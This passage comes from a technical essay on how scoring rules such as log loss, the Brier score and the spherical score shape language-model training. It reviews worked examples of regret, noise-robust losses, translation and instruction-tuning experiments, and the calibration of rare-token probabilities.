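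| Rule | Regret from ignoring the garbage | Regret from the ordinary mistake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.082 | 0.020 | 4 |
| Brier | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Spherical | 0.00000005 | 0.014 | 0.000004 |

If these two problems were equally common and a network could fix only one, learning the garbage would improve its log loss more than fixing the ordinary mistake. Fixing the ordinary mistake would help far more under the Brier score, and learning the garbage would bring almost no improvement under the spherical score.

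Shao and colleagues ran into the same weakness with label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly across tokens and is often used to prevent overconfidence. In an example with 100 possible tokens, the target gave 90% of the probability to one token and spread the other 10% evenly over all 100. A forecast that ignored the smoothing had an expected log score of minus infinity, but its expected spherical score was 0.9010, against 0.9011 for the best possible forecast. Because the bounded rules penalized unsmoothed forecasts too little, Shao and colleagues had to add a logarithmic term for tokens with too little probability.

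So a bounded rule may help an imperfect model ignore garbage, but it gives the same discount to correct words that are equally rare. Ignoring random garbage also may not free much capacity, since a network can accommodate it fairly easily by leaving a little probability on everything.

### Removing garbage instead of discounting it

A developer who wants the clean distribution to be the optimum has to change the data or give up propriety. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed leaving out the training examples with the highest log loss. They examined 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to summarize news, and found that 35% contained facts that were not in the article text. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. One of them, about new Microsoft software, mentioned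 Thursday, though the text gave no day.

Their method first trains a model on all the data, since even a headline with an invented fact can teach it to write fluently. As training continues, the program tracks recent losses and skips the examples with the highest losses. The developer chooses in advance what fraction to skip. In their tests, people rated the method's summaries as more factually accurate than those of models trained in the usual way, and about as accurate as the human-written headlines.

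If we applied this idea to single tokens in the example above, dropping the 1% with the highest loss would recover the clean distribution exactly. But the same rule would also delete a correct word that appeared 1% of the time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, point out that a token may have a high loss because it is an error, because the context allows many good continuations, or because the model hasn't learned enough yet.

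Li and colleagues therefore look at the rest of the forecast too, and drop a token if the distance between the forecast and the outcome is too large. The square of this distance is the Brier loss. Suppose a model gives the actual token a probability of 0.01. If it spreads the other 0.99 evenly over 99 tokens, the distance is 0.995, but if it puts all of it on one wrong token, the distance is 1.4. The log loss is 4.6 in both cases. The method uses the Brier loss only to choose which tokens to keep, and still trains on those tokens with log loss.

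In one test, they added up to half a million untranslated or scrambled sentences to a million pairs of English and French sentences. Their method improved translation by more than 2 points over ordinary log loss on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. In another test, on four language pairs, they discarded 60% of the sentences. Choosing which to discard by distance gave a BLEU score 0.88 points higher than choosing by log loss, and 2.43 points higher than choosing at random.

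Li and colleagues also compare their method with TaiLr, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2023. TaiLr multiplies each token's log loss by a weight that shrinks when the model assigns the token a low probability. The weighted loss still depends only on the probability of the token that occurred, but it is no longer a plain logarithm, so by the uniqueness theorem it can't be proper.

Most of these experiments involved translation and summarization. In pretraining, developers deal with garbage mainly by filtering it out beforehand, which helps under any scoring rule. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes noise-tolerant training methods as largely unexplored for pretraining. It proposes a short first stage of training on synthetic data. With a billion-parameter model and 15% noise, 65 million synthetic tokens let the model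 reach the same final loss with 49% less ordinary training text.

### When every rule gives the same model

People who think the choice of rule hardly matters point out that all strictly proper rules have the same optimum. No real model reaches that optimum, but one common way of missing it still leads to the same forecast under every rule.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between several contexts, perhaps because it sees only the last few words. It has to give the same forecast p in all of them, but p can be any list of probabilities. Let wₓ be the share of occasions on which context x occurs, and qₓ(i) the true probability of token i in that context. The model's expected score over the whole group is

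Σₓ wₓ Σᵢ qₓ(i) S(p, i) = Σᵢ [Σₓ wₓ qₓ(i)] S(p, i)

The bracketed expression is the average probability of token i across the group, so the right-hand side is the expected score of p when tokens follow this average distribution. Any strictly proper rule gives its best expected score to a forecast equal to that average. Log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score therefore all lead to the same forecast, even though it may be wrong in every context in the group.

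For example, a model might see only the word "New". In 60% of cases the text is about American cities, where the next word is "York" with probability 0.8 and "Zealand" with probability 0.05. In the other 40% it is about rugby, where those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The best forecast under any of the rules is 0.52 for "York", 0.35 for "Zealand" and 0.13 for everything else.

The proof also works for a finite training set, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. If a model is just a table of how often each word followed each pair of words, fitting it with any strictly proper rule produces the same table.

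Different rules can therefore produce different models only if something prevents the network from reaching the forecasts that are best under all of them. The network may be unable to produce those forecasts, individually or in combination. In a typical language model, the last layer computes 100,000 or more logits from only a few thousand numbers, so it can't produce some combinations of logits. The data are also finite. Most long contexts occur only once, and a network free to treat each of them separately would give the observed next token a probability of 1 under any rule. Developers avoid this by making contexts share parameters, penalizing large parameters or stopping early, and the rule can then affect the resulting compromise. Finally, training may end before the network reaches its best possible forecast, and the rules correct mistakes at different speeds.

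All of this applies to real networks, which also have to learn which contexts to distinguish. The proof takes the groups as given, but a network with limited capacity forms its own, and the best choice can depend on the rule. Imagine that a network has room to learn one more distinction, and that two equally common kinds of position would benefit:

- At the first kind, one of two tokens has a probability of 0.5 overall, but 0.6 in half the contexts and 0.4 in the other half.
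- At the second kind, one of two tokens has a probability of 0.05 overall, but 0.1 in half the contexts and zero in the other half.

Learning the first distinction lowers the log loss at those positions by 0.020 and learning the second lowers it by 0.036, so the second is more valuable under log loss. Under Brier loss the first is more valuable, because learning it lowers the loss by 0.020 and learning the second lowers it by only 0.005.

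Larger networks and more data should make such conflicts less important, because a model with very low log regret must also have low Brier regret. How close today's models are to such low regret is an empirical question.

### What correlated metrics can tell us

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao et al., 2025) provides some evidence that the rules agree in practice. It estimates the Brier score from pairs of samples, adding a point for each sample that matches the true text and subtracting a point if the samples match each other. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first one occurs. Each sample has a 0.7 chance of being right, and the two samples match each other with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The average score is 2 × 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.86, which is also what the Brier formula gives. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate,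 so the program averages over many positions.

Shao and colleagues' metric, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the averages for runs of one, two, three and four tokens, multiplied by 100. A sample counts as right only if the whole run matches. They trained ordinary language models with 281 million to 849 million parameters on about 230 billion tokens and tested BrierLM on them. The smallest model scored 6.05 and the largest 8.98.

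They measured both BrierLM and cross-entropy at many points during the training of these models. The correlation of −0.966 mentioned earlier is the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the points follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was −0.991. (Both are negative because a better model has a higher BrierLM but a lower cross-entropy.)

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found something similar in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and compared several measures for predicting benchmark accuracy, including the log-probability of the correct answer, the loss on held-out text and the Brier score. All the measures worked about equally well, each accounting for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. Krajewski and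 colleagues conclude that developers can choose whichever is most convenient.

These results support using the Brier score to evaluate models. They don't show that training with it would produce the same model, because both comparisons used networks trained with log loss. Such networks differ mainly in size and training time, and a larger or better-trained network tends to do better on every reasonable measure.

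The correlation implies little about training, as a simple example shows. If three tokens have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a forecast moves in a straight line from one third each towards those values, the expected log score and the expected Brier score both rise at every step, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. But the two scores can rank forecasts off this line differently, as they did with the two faulty forecasts in the first worked example. Training with a different loss can take a network off the path it would have followed under log loss, and measurements made along that path can't show where the network would end up.

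The correlations also cover a wide range of model quality, from early checkpoints to finished models, which makes a high value more likely. Even so, a Pearson correlation of −0.966 leaves about 7% of the variation in one metric unexplained by the other. Because both metrics are averages over ordinary text, a change confined to rare tokens might alter the cross-entropy while barely affecting BrierLM. To find out whether the choice of training loss matters, researchers have to train otherwise identical networks with different rules and compare the results.

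## Whether models trained with different rules turn out different

### Training from scratch

In a 2024 paper, Shao and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to translate sentences and summarize news articles, changing only the loss. Each network received the source text and predicted the output one token at a time. The training data were 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, 35.8 million English-French pairs, and 311,000 news articles with summaries.

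On all three datasets, log loss learned fastest and produced the best output. The spherical score came second and the Brier score third.

This result favours log loss, but the comparison was not quite fair. The training settings came from work with log loss. The networks for each task also had the same number of training steps (200,000 for English-German and 300,000 for English-French), so the results can't show whether the Brier score leads to a worse network or just takes longer to reach an equally good one.

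The experiments were also small by current standards. The largest network, for English-French, was a "Transformer-big" with about 200 million parameters. If its batch size of 32,000 counts tokens, as is usual in translation research, it processed just under 10 billion tokens, including repeats. Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,000 times as many parameters and trained on more than 1,500 times as many tokens. Translations are also easier to predict than open-ended text, because the source sentence rules out most continuations. Shao and colleagues didn't pretrain a large language model with each rule because of the cost.

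### Switching rules late in training

They then tried an approach that takes less compute, training with log loss for most of the run and switching to another rule near the end. For English-German, they switched 50,000 steps before the end and kept the total number of steps the same. The table gives BLEU scores for the translations and ROUGE-1 scores for the summaries. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary. Higher is better for both.

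| Task | Log loss throughout | Switch to Brier | Switch to spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German (BLEU) | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| English-French (BLEU) | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-1) | 39.72 | 40.20 | 40.20 |

Switching helped in every case, though only by about half a point or less. The three larger translation gains were statistically significant. Shao and colleagues suggest that the rules complement each other because the network may get stuck where it can't easily improve under log loss, and a second rule with the same optimum may get it out.

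Another explanation is that the new rules made the forecasts more concentrated, and that more concentrated forecasts score better on these tests. Shao and colleagues also tested an improper loss from their earlier work, designed to make a model's forecasts more concentrated than the data. It scored 27.80 on English-German, 42.05 on English-French and 40.15 on the summaries. Depending on the test, it achieved between a fifth and nearly all of the gain from switching to the Brier score, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require a proper rule.

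The method produced much larger gains on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two language models already pretrained with log loss. The researchers instruction-tuned both on 52,000 examples, using a different rule each time, and then had the models translate between English and German and between English and Chinese.

| Model and test | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, English to German | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
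| 7B, average of four directions | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| 13B, English to German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| 13B, average of four directions | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

For the 7B model, changing the rule helped about as much as nearly doubling the number of parameters. The average gain for the 13B model was at most half as large, and its gain in translating from English to German was close to zero. The gain may shrink as models grow, or the difference may be due to chance, since there are only two sizes and one reported score for each model and translation direction. On MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, the 7B and 13B models trained with the bounded rules did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information. The models trained with log loss did better at writing, role-play and questions about science and technology.

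### Why a better translation score does not mean better probabilities

Shao and colleagues also tracked all three scores on the English-German test set after the switch. Training with either the Brier or the spherical score as the loss improved both of those scores and BLEU, but the log score fell sharply. When training continued with log loss, all of them stayed about the same.

They conclude that the rules can pull a network in conflicting directions even though they share an optimum, and that researchers shouldn't evaluate language models by perplexity alone. That seems right, but we can't tell from the rise in BLEU which network had the better probabilities. The program chose its translations by beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and then returns the most probable complete one it found. In many systems, including some of these, an adjustment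 for length also affects the choice. The rest of the forecast affects BLEU only if it changes which translation is returned.

A perfect model can even do worse on such a test than one with distorted probabilities. Suppose a translation has two words, and the first is "the" with probability 0.7 or "a" with probability 0.3. Only one word can follow "a", but ten other words can follow "the", one with probability 0.19 and nine with probability 0.09 each. The most probable translation therefore starts with "a". It has probability 0.3, while the most probable one starting with "the" has probability 0.7 × 0.19 ≈ 0.13. If the reference translation is a random draw from the true distribution, the "a" translation matches it on 0.6 words on average.

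A second model might sharpen each forecast, as a temperature of 0.5 would. It gives "the" a probability of 0.84 and the most likely word after it 0.33, so that two-word translation now has a probability of 0.28, against 0.16 for the one starting with "a". Beam search returns the "the" translation, which matches the reference on 0.83 words on average. The second model's translations therefore score better than the first's, even though its probabilities are wrong.

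Label smoothing, the guard against overconfidence mentioned earlier, complicates the comparison further. In a test on ten smaller translation datasets, networks trained without smoothing averaged 32.81 BLEU with log loss, 33.44 after a switch to the Brier score and 33.75 after a switch to the spherical score. Log loss with smoothing averaged 33.91. The Brier and spherical scores surpassed that, with 34.49 and 34.43, only after Shao and colleagues built smoothing into them with their extra logarithmic term. On these datasets, adding smoothing to log loss therefore helped more than switching to either rule without smoothing, which a comparison of only the unsmoothed networks would not have shown.

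Even so, the experiment shows that the rules produce different networks. After the switch to a bounded rule, the forecasts were better by the Brier and spherical scores but worse by the log score, so the two networks made different errors.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real-world events with yes-or-no outcomes, rewarding each model with one of five proper scoring rules. The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. The model trained with the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error, meaning that its stated probabilities agreed best with how often the events happened. The models differed less in overall accuracy than in how they used probabilities. The result shows that proper rules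 aren't interchangeable even when the task is to report an honest probability. It doesn't show what would happen in pretraining, because the models were forecasting events rather than the next token, and the rules served as rewards in later training.

### Judging text by sampling it

Tests based on sampling avoid the problem with beam search because sampling produces unlikely tokens about as often as the model predicts. If a model puts 2% of its probability on unsuitable tokens at every step, a sampled text of 20 tokens has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

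*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* compares versions of OPT-125M, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-1.3B trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles with either log loss or the Brier score. Each model then continued passages from four datasets by plain sampling. The main measure was Mauve, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distribution of a model's texts with that of human texts.

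| Model | Loss | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | WebText | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Log | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| | Brier | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | Log | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| | Brier | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Log | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| | Brier | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Log loss did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the Brier score did better in two, and two were ties. Many of the gaps are small compared with the standard errors, which reach 0.048, but the two largest gaps, both for OPT-125M, are not.

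The ranking reversed when the researchers added the paper's proposed method, which inserts a few random synonyms into the context before the model predicts the next token, both in training and when generating text. Results improved with both rules, but they improved more with the Brier score, which came out ahead in eleven of the twelve comparisons. GPT-2 on WebText, for example, scored 0.67 with the Brier score and 0.57 with log loss. The theory of scoring rules does not predict this reversal. If a change to the context can reverse the ranking, neither result alone shows that one rule is better for generating text.

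### Brier loss in text generators that remove noise

Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) compared the scoring rules in language flows, which generate text by removing noise step by step. Unlike an ordinary language model, a flow works on all positions at once. At each step it predicts a probability for every token at every position, then uses the probabilities as weights to average the vectors that represent the tokens. The next step starts from a slightly cleaner version of the text.

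Jiang and colleagues started with two pretrained models, one with about 171 million parameters for OpenWebText (web pages) and one with about 140 million for LM1B (mostly single sentences from news articles). They then trained each model for 100,000 more updates, or about 614 million tokens, with one of several losses. The Brier version compared the predicted probabilities with the true token. One control used cross-entropy, and another used the squared distance between the averaged vector and the true token's vector. The token vectors stayed fixed in the versions compared here. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

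They measured the quality of generated text with generative perplexity, the perplexity of the text under another language model, GPT-2 large. Lower is better. They also estimated the models' perplexity on real text that was not in the training data.

| Loss | OpenWebText, generated | OpenWebText, real | LM1B, generated | LM1B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 34.87 | 41.62 | 80.08 | 55.45 |
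| Squared distance between vectors | 43.71 | 40.41 | 83.63 | 54.38 |
| Cross-entropy | 53.59 | 38.39 | 89.87 | 46.36 |

The order reverses between the two measures. The Brier version generated the text that GPT-2 found most predictable, but the cross-entropy version assigned the highest probability to real text. (A second estimate of perplexity on real text put the Brier version slightly ahead on OpenWebText and cross-entropy ahead on LM1B.)

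Generative perplexity has a similar weakness to BLEU, because predictable text can score very well even when it is bad, as when a model keeps repeating itself. On OpenWebText, 9.8% of the four-token sequences in the Brier version's output had already appeared in the same text, compared with 6.6% for the squared-distance version and 5.1% for cross-entropy. The Brier version also used a less varied mix of tokens.

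Jiang and colleagues ran every model with different numbers of steps, so their results can be compared at about the same level of repetition. More steps make the text both more predictable and more repetitive. The table shows the OpenWebText settings at which repetition was almost equal.

| Loss | Steps | Repeated four-token sequences | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 128 | 6.6% | 45.8 |
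| Squared distance between vectors | 256 | 6.6% | 43.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 512 | 6.7% | 46.5 |

Most of the Brier version's advantage disappears in this comparison. It reaches a similar balance of predictability and repetition in a quarter of the steps cross-entropy needs, which saves computing time, but its text is not clearly better. Repetition doesn't explain the gain on LM1B, where all three versions repeated less than 0.2% of four-token sequences and the Brier version repeated slightly less than the others. Its tokens were only slightly less varied there.

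The models were pretrained with cross-entropy, so this experiment, like the translation experiments that switched rules late in training, tests the Brier score as a second stage of training. It gives no evidence about a flow trained with the Brier score from the start.

### Minus p, an improper relative of the Brier score

Some researchers have also trained models with rules that aren't proper. The simplest uses pᵢ, the probability the model gives to the correct token i, as the score, so the loss is −pᵢ. This score is the Brier score, 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ², without the sum of squares and divided by 2.

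Without that sum, the best forecast puts all its weight on the most likely token. The expected score is then Σ qᵢpᵢ, an average of the true probabilities pᵢ weighted by the forecast qᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest true probability. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a forecast that matches them has an expected score of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, while a forecast of certainty for the first token scores 0.7 on average.

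Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied minus p as part of a family of losses for instruction tuning and similar training on example answers:

(1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches zero, this loss tends to −log p, and with α = 1 it is −p plus a constant. For values in between, we minimize the expected loss by maximizing Σ qᵢpᵢ^α while the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another has no first-order effect on the sum, so qᵢpᵢ^(α−1) is the same for every token. This makes pᵢ proportional to qᵢ^(1/(1−α)).

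The ideal forecast is the true distribution at a temperature of 1 − α. With α = 0.5, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The loss is therefore improper for every α above zero. A larger α makes the ideal forecast more overconfident, and the forecast approaches certainty as α approaches 1.

Li and colleagues compared minus p with log loss across eight base models and 27 benchmarks. They found that the better choice depended on how well the base model could already predict the training answers, measured by the average probability it gave to the answers' tokens. The table shows four of their results, with average accuracy on the maths and medical tests and the percentage of exact answers on the puzzles, which involve text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

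| Task and base model | Average probability before training | Log loss | Minus p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Other tests gave similar results. Minus p did better on coding with a model specialized in code, by 77.8 to 74.7. Log loss did better in seven languages that the base models barely knew, including Yoruba and Zulu, with averages of 16.1 against 11.5 for one model and 16.2 against 13.3 for another. In a comparison of general instruction-following, a judge preferred the minus p version in 41% of cases for a model with 3 billion parameters, 50% for one with 7 billion and 58% for one with 14 billion. (The larger models also had lower learning rates, so size wasn't the only difference between them.)

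The results differ because the two losses correct unlikely tokens by different amounts. If p is the probability the model gave the right token, the slope with respect to that token's logit has size p(1 − p) for minus p and 1 − p for log loss. When p is 0.01, the correction is 0.0099 under minus p and 0.99 under log loss. Training with minus p therefore barely changes a model that is already good at the subject in response to unlikely tokens in the training answers, which may be mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording. But a model that is bad at the subject gives almost every right token a low probability, so it learns very little from minus p.

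In a further test of this account, Li and colleagues kept log loss but left out every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. The two maths models in the table then scored 32.0 and 38.2, about as well as with minus p. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from any other feature of the loss's shape.

The way the models were tested may also account for some of the maths gains. For maths, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem at temperature 1, so one bad token could spoil a long solution. Training with minus p tends to make a model more certain, so it samples bad tokens less often. Lowering the temperature of the log-trained model would have a similar effect without changing the training. Minus p had no consistent advantage on the medical tests, which used temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely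 token.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when some training answers are wrong, using OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. With clean data, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 95.0% when trained with log loss and 93.4% when trained with minus p. After they added what they describe as a small amount of label noise, the model trained with log loss fell to 27.0%, close to guessing among four options, while the one trained with minus p scored 91.6%. The fall is puzzling because an ideal forecast under log loss still ranks the right answer first if most of the labels for a question are right. It must therefore come from how the network learned from a few thousand noisy examples rather than from the optimum of log loss.

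Their mathematical analysis covers only the start of training, where it compares how quickly the two losses would raise the chance that a token sampled from the model matches the true one. That chance is the expected value of p, so the analysis compares the losses on the quantity that minus p was designed to increase. For strong models, the proof also requires enough of the training labels to be wrong.

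These experiments didn't include the Brier score, but its formula suggests similar results to minus p, because it also corrects unlikely tokens only weakly. A model trained with it would probably be less affected by bad tokens when it already knows the subject, and learn slowly when it doesn't. This fits the results of Shao and colleagues, in which the Brier score came last when networks started from scratch but helped when they had already learned with log loss. Unlike minus p, the Brier score includes a sum of squares that stops the model from becoming more certain than the evidence justifies, at least when the data show how often each continuation occurs.

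The same distinction arises in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) treats the distribution of a model's final answers to a problem as a forecast of the correct answer. Pass@1, a common measure of success, is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, which is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Training for pass@1 alone therefore creates the same incentive as minus p, and a model unsure between several answers does best by always giving the most likely one. The paper proposes the Brier score of the answers as a proper alternative. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model then gets its best expected score by giving that answer on 60% of its attempts.

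## What each rule does to the probabilities of rare tokens

Minus p and the Brier score both correct the probability of an unlikely token only weakly. Nearly every token in the vocabulary is unlikely at any position in a text, so we should expect the proper rules to differ most in how they treat unlikely tokens. Regret measures this difference exactly.

### Relative and absolute error

Write each forecast probability as the true one plus an error, pᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ. The errors add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The log regret is then

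Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −Σ qᵢ log(1 + eᵢ/qᵢ)

When x is small, log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Putting this into the formula gives −Σ eᵢ + ½ Σ eᵢ²/qᵢ, and the first sum is zero, so

log regret ≈ ½ Σ eᵢ²/qᵢ

The Brier regret is simply Σ eᵢ², with no approximation. These formulas extend MacKay's result for two outcomes to a whole vocabulary.

Each term of the log formula equals ½ qᵢ(eᵢ/qᵢ)², which is half the squared relative error, weighted by how often the token occurs. In this sense log loss penalizes relative error, while the Brier and spherical scores penalize absolute error. For small errors, the spherical score's regret is the squared length of the component of the error perpendicular to q, divided by 2‖q‖. Log loss still gives less weight to rarer tokens. If a token becomes 100 times rarer, the penalty for a 10% relative error in its probability falls by a factor of 100 under log loss and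 10,000 under the Brier score.

There are also many rare tokens. Suppose a tenth of the probability at some position belongs to n equally likely tokens, and a model overestimates half of them by 50% and underestimates the other half by 50%. The log regret is 0.014 for any n. The Brier regret is 0.0025/n, so it falls from 0.00025 for ten tokens to 0.00000025 for 10,000.

### A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000

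The approximation works only when the error is small compared with the true probability, so we need the full formulas for larger errors. As an example, we can consider a position where one token has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and group all other tokens into a single alternative. Log loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms.

| Forecast for the rare token | Log regret (nats) | Brier regret |
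|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (100 times too low) | 0.00036 | 0.00000002 |
| 1 in 100 (100 times too high) | 0.0095 | 0.0002 |

Giving probability 0.6 to one of two equally likely tokens raises the expected loss by 0.020 under either rule. A network would have to underestimate the rare token at about 56 positions to lose that much log score, but at about a million positions to lose that much Brier score. A network of limited size would therefore gain little under the Brier score by using capacity to correct the rare token's probability.

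In the second row, overestimating the token's probability by a factor of 100 increases expected loss 26 times as much as underestimating it by the same factor. This goes against the common picture that log loss simply pushes small probabilities up. Over 10,000 occasions, the token occurs about once. Compared with forecasting the true probability, a forecast of 1 in a million adds 4.6 nats of loss on that occasion and saves about 1 nat in total on the others. A forecast of 1 in 100 saves 4.6 nats when the token occurs but adds about 0.01 on each of the other 9,999 occasions, or about 99 in total.

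For a rare token with true probability q, the log regret is close to q(r − 1 − log r), where r is the forecast divided by q. The regret grows in proportion to r as r rises, and grows without limit but only logarithmically as r falls towards zero. In the example, the forecast would have to drop below 10⁻⁴⁵ to produce as much regret as a forecast of 1 in 100. Log loss does have the hypersensitivity that Selten objected to, but at ordinary magnitudes it penalizes overestimating a rare token's probability more than underestimating it by the same factor.

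### Putting log loss back for the tail alone

Label smoothing adds an artificial tail of known shape to the target distribution. In Shao and colleagues' 100-label example, a smoothing factor of 0.1 gives the right label a target probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. The table gives the expected scores under all three rules.

| Forecast | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probability on the right label | −∞ | 0.8020 | 0.9010 |
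| The smoothed target | −0.7778 | 0.8119 | 0.9011 |

Nearly all of the Brier regret of 0.0099 comes from the right label, whose probability is too high by 0.099. The 99 missing labels together contribute only 0.0001. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but if a model gave each wrong label a probability of one in a million, its log regret would still be 0.59, while its Brier regret would stay at 0.0099.

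Shao and colleagues' repair adds one term to the smoothed score:

(ε/m) × Σ log pⱼ, summed over the labels with pⱼ below ε/m

Here ε is the smoothing factor and m is the number of labels, so the threshold in the example is 0.001. The term is never positive, and it is zero at the target because every label there has at least the threshold probability. The best forecast therefore stays the same, and the score remains strictly proper. Below the threshold, the slope of the logarithm provides the correction that the bounded rules lack.

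In the translation tests on ten smaller datasets, training with the smoothed Brier and spherical scores gave averages of 33.80 and 33.89 BLEU, slightly below the 33.91 for smoothed log loss. Adding the logarithmic term raised both averages above 33.91.

This method of setting the threshold requires knowing the minimum probability a label can have. Label smoothing guarantees every label a probability of at least ε/m, but in ordinary text some tokens have a true probability of one in a billion, and nobody knows which. A developer who wanted accurate probabilities for naturally rare tokens therefore could not use this method.

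### Do real models get rare text right?

It is hard to check whether a model's probabilities for rare tokens are calibrated, because most tokens seldom appear in any test set. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. The paper therefore pools all tokens by the probability the model gave them and compares the average probability in each pool with how often those tokens occurred. By this measure, the calibration of Baichuan-2 7B improved steadily during training. But with ten pools of equal width, every probability below 0.1 falls into the same pool, where an overestimate of one rare token's probability can cancel an underestimate of another's.

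In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) made a language whose probabilities they knew. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sequences. The new models underestimated the probabilities of these sequences on average, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. Training on more data (up to 30 million sequences) reduced the error, but the gains eventually levelled off.

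Part of this result follows from how LeBrun and colleagues measured error. They averaged the log of the model's probability minus the log of the true probability, over samples from the language. That average is the negative of the KL divergence, so it is negative for every imperfect model, even one that overestimates the probability of every rare outcome. The larger error for rarer sequences is more informative, though rare sequences also tend to be longer, and log errors add up over tokens.

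Their other test doesn't have this problem. They damaged the test sequences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, and found that the model gave the damaged text too much probability. The model therefore misallocated some of the probability in its tail, giving too little to rare but well-formed sentences and too much to nonsense.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, looked for a related fault in much larger models, up to about 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's average log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it generated. The two are equal for a perfect model. In the base models, entropy was higher than log loss on human text, and the gap widened as the generated text got longer. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap was nearly as big in large models as in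 small ones, but on code it shrank moderately with size.

All of these models were trained with log loss, and neither study trained a comparison model with another rule. The results therefore don't show that log loss caused the faults in the tails of the models' distributions.

Later training also changes the probabilities of rare tokens. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports a test in which the most likely token should have had an average probability of 23%. Its actual average was 28% in base models and 66% in chat models, which gave less probability to other valid answers.

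### What limited data and softmax add

Some tail errors would occur under any scoring rule, because the data contain too little information. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% by counting takes around 100 occurrences of the token, and so about a million occurrences of the context. A network does better by generalizing from similar contexts, but its estimate is then less accurate if the token's probability differs between those contexts.

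More text helps slowly because it also brings new rare items. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of word frequencies, where the item of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. After m draws, the items seen exactly once make up a share of the sample proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For the stories, α was 1.114, so a thousand times as much data would only halve that share. For the code, α was 1.5, so the same increase would cut the share to a tenth of its original value. They suggest that a model may become incoherent after sampling something it has seen only once, and that this explains why text improves so little with scale. The predicted rates came close to the measured ones, but the comparison covered only three datasets.

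The output layer is another possible source of error. Each logit is the product of a hidden vector h and a fixed output vector wₖ for that token. Because h is much shorter than the vocabulary, some combinations of logits are out of reach, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. Here the choice of rule does matter. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use the fact that at the log-loss optimum

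Σ pₖwₖ = Σ qₖwₖ

so the average output vector is the same under the forecast and the truth. This follows from the slope of log loss, which is pₖ − qₖ for each logit once we average over outcomes. The Brier slope has the extra factor pₖ, so the corresponding condition gives almost no weight to errors on tokens with small forecast probabilities. A network short of room would settle for a different tail.

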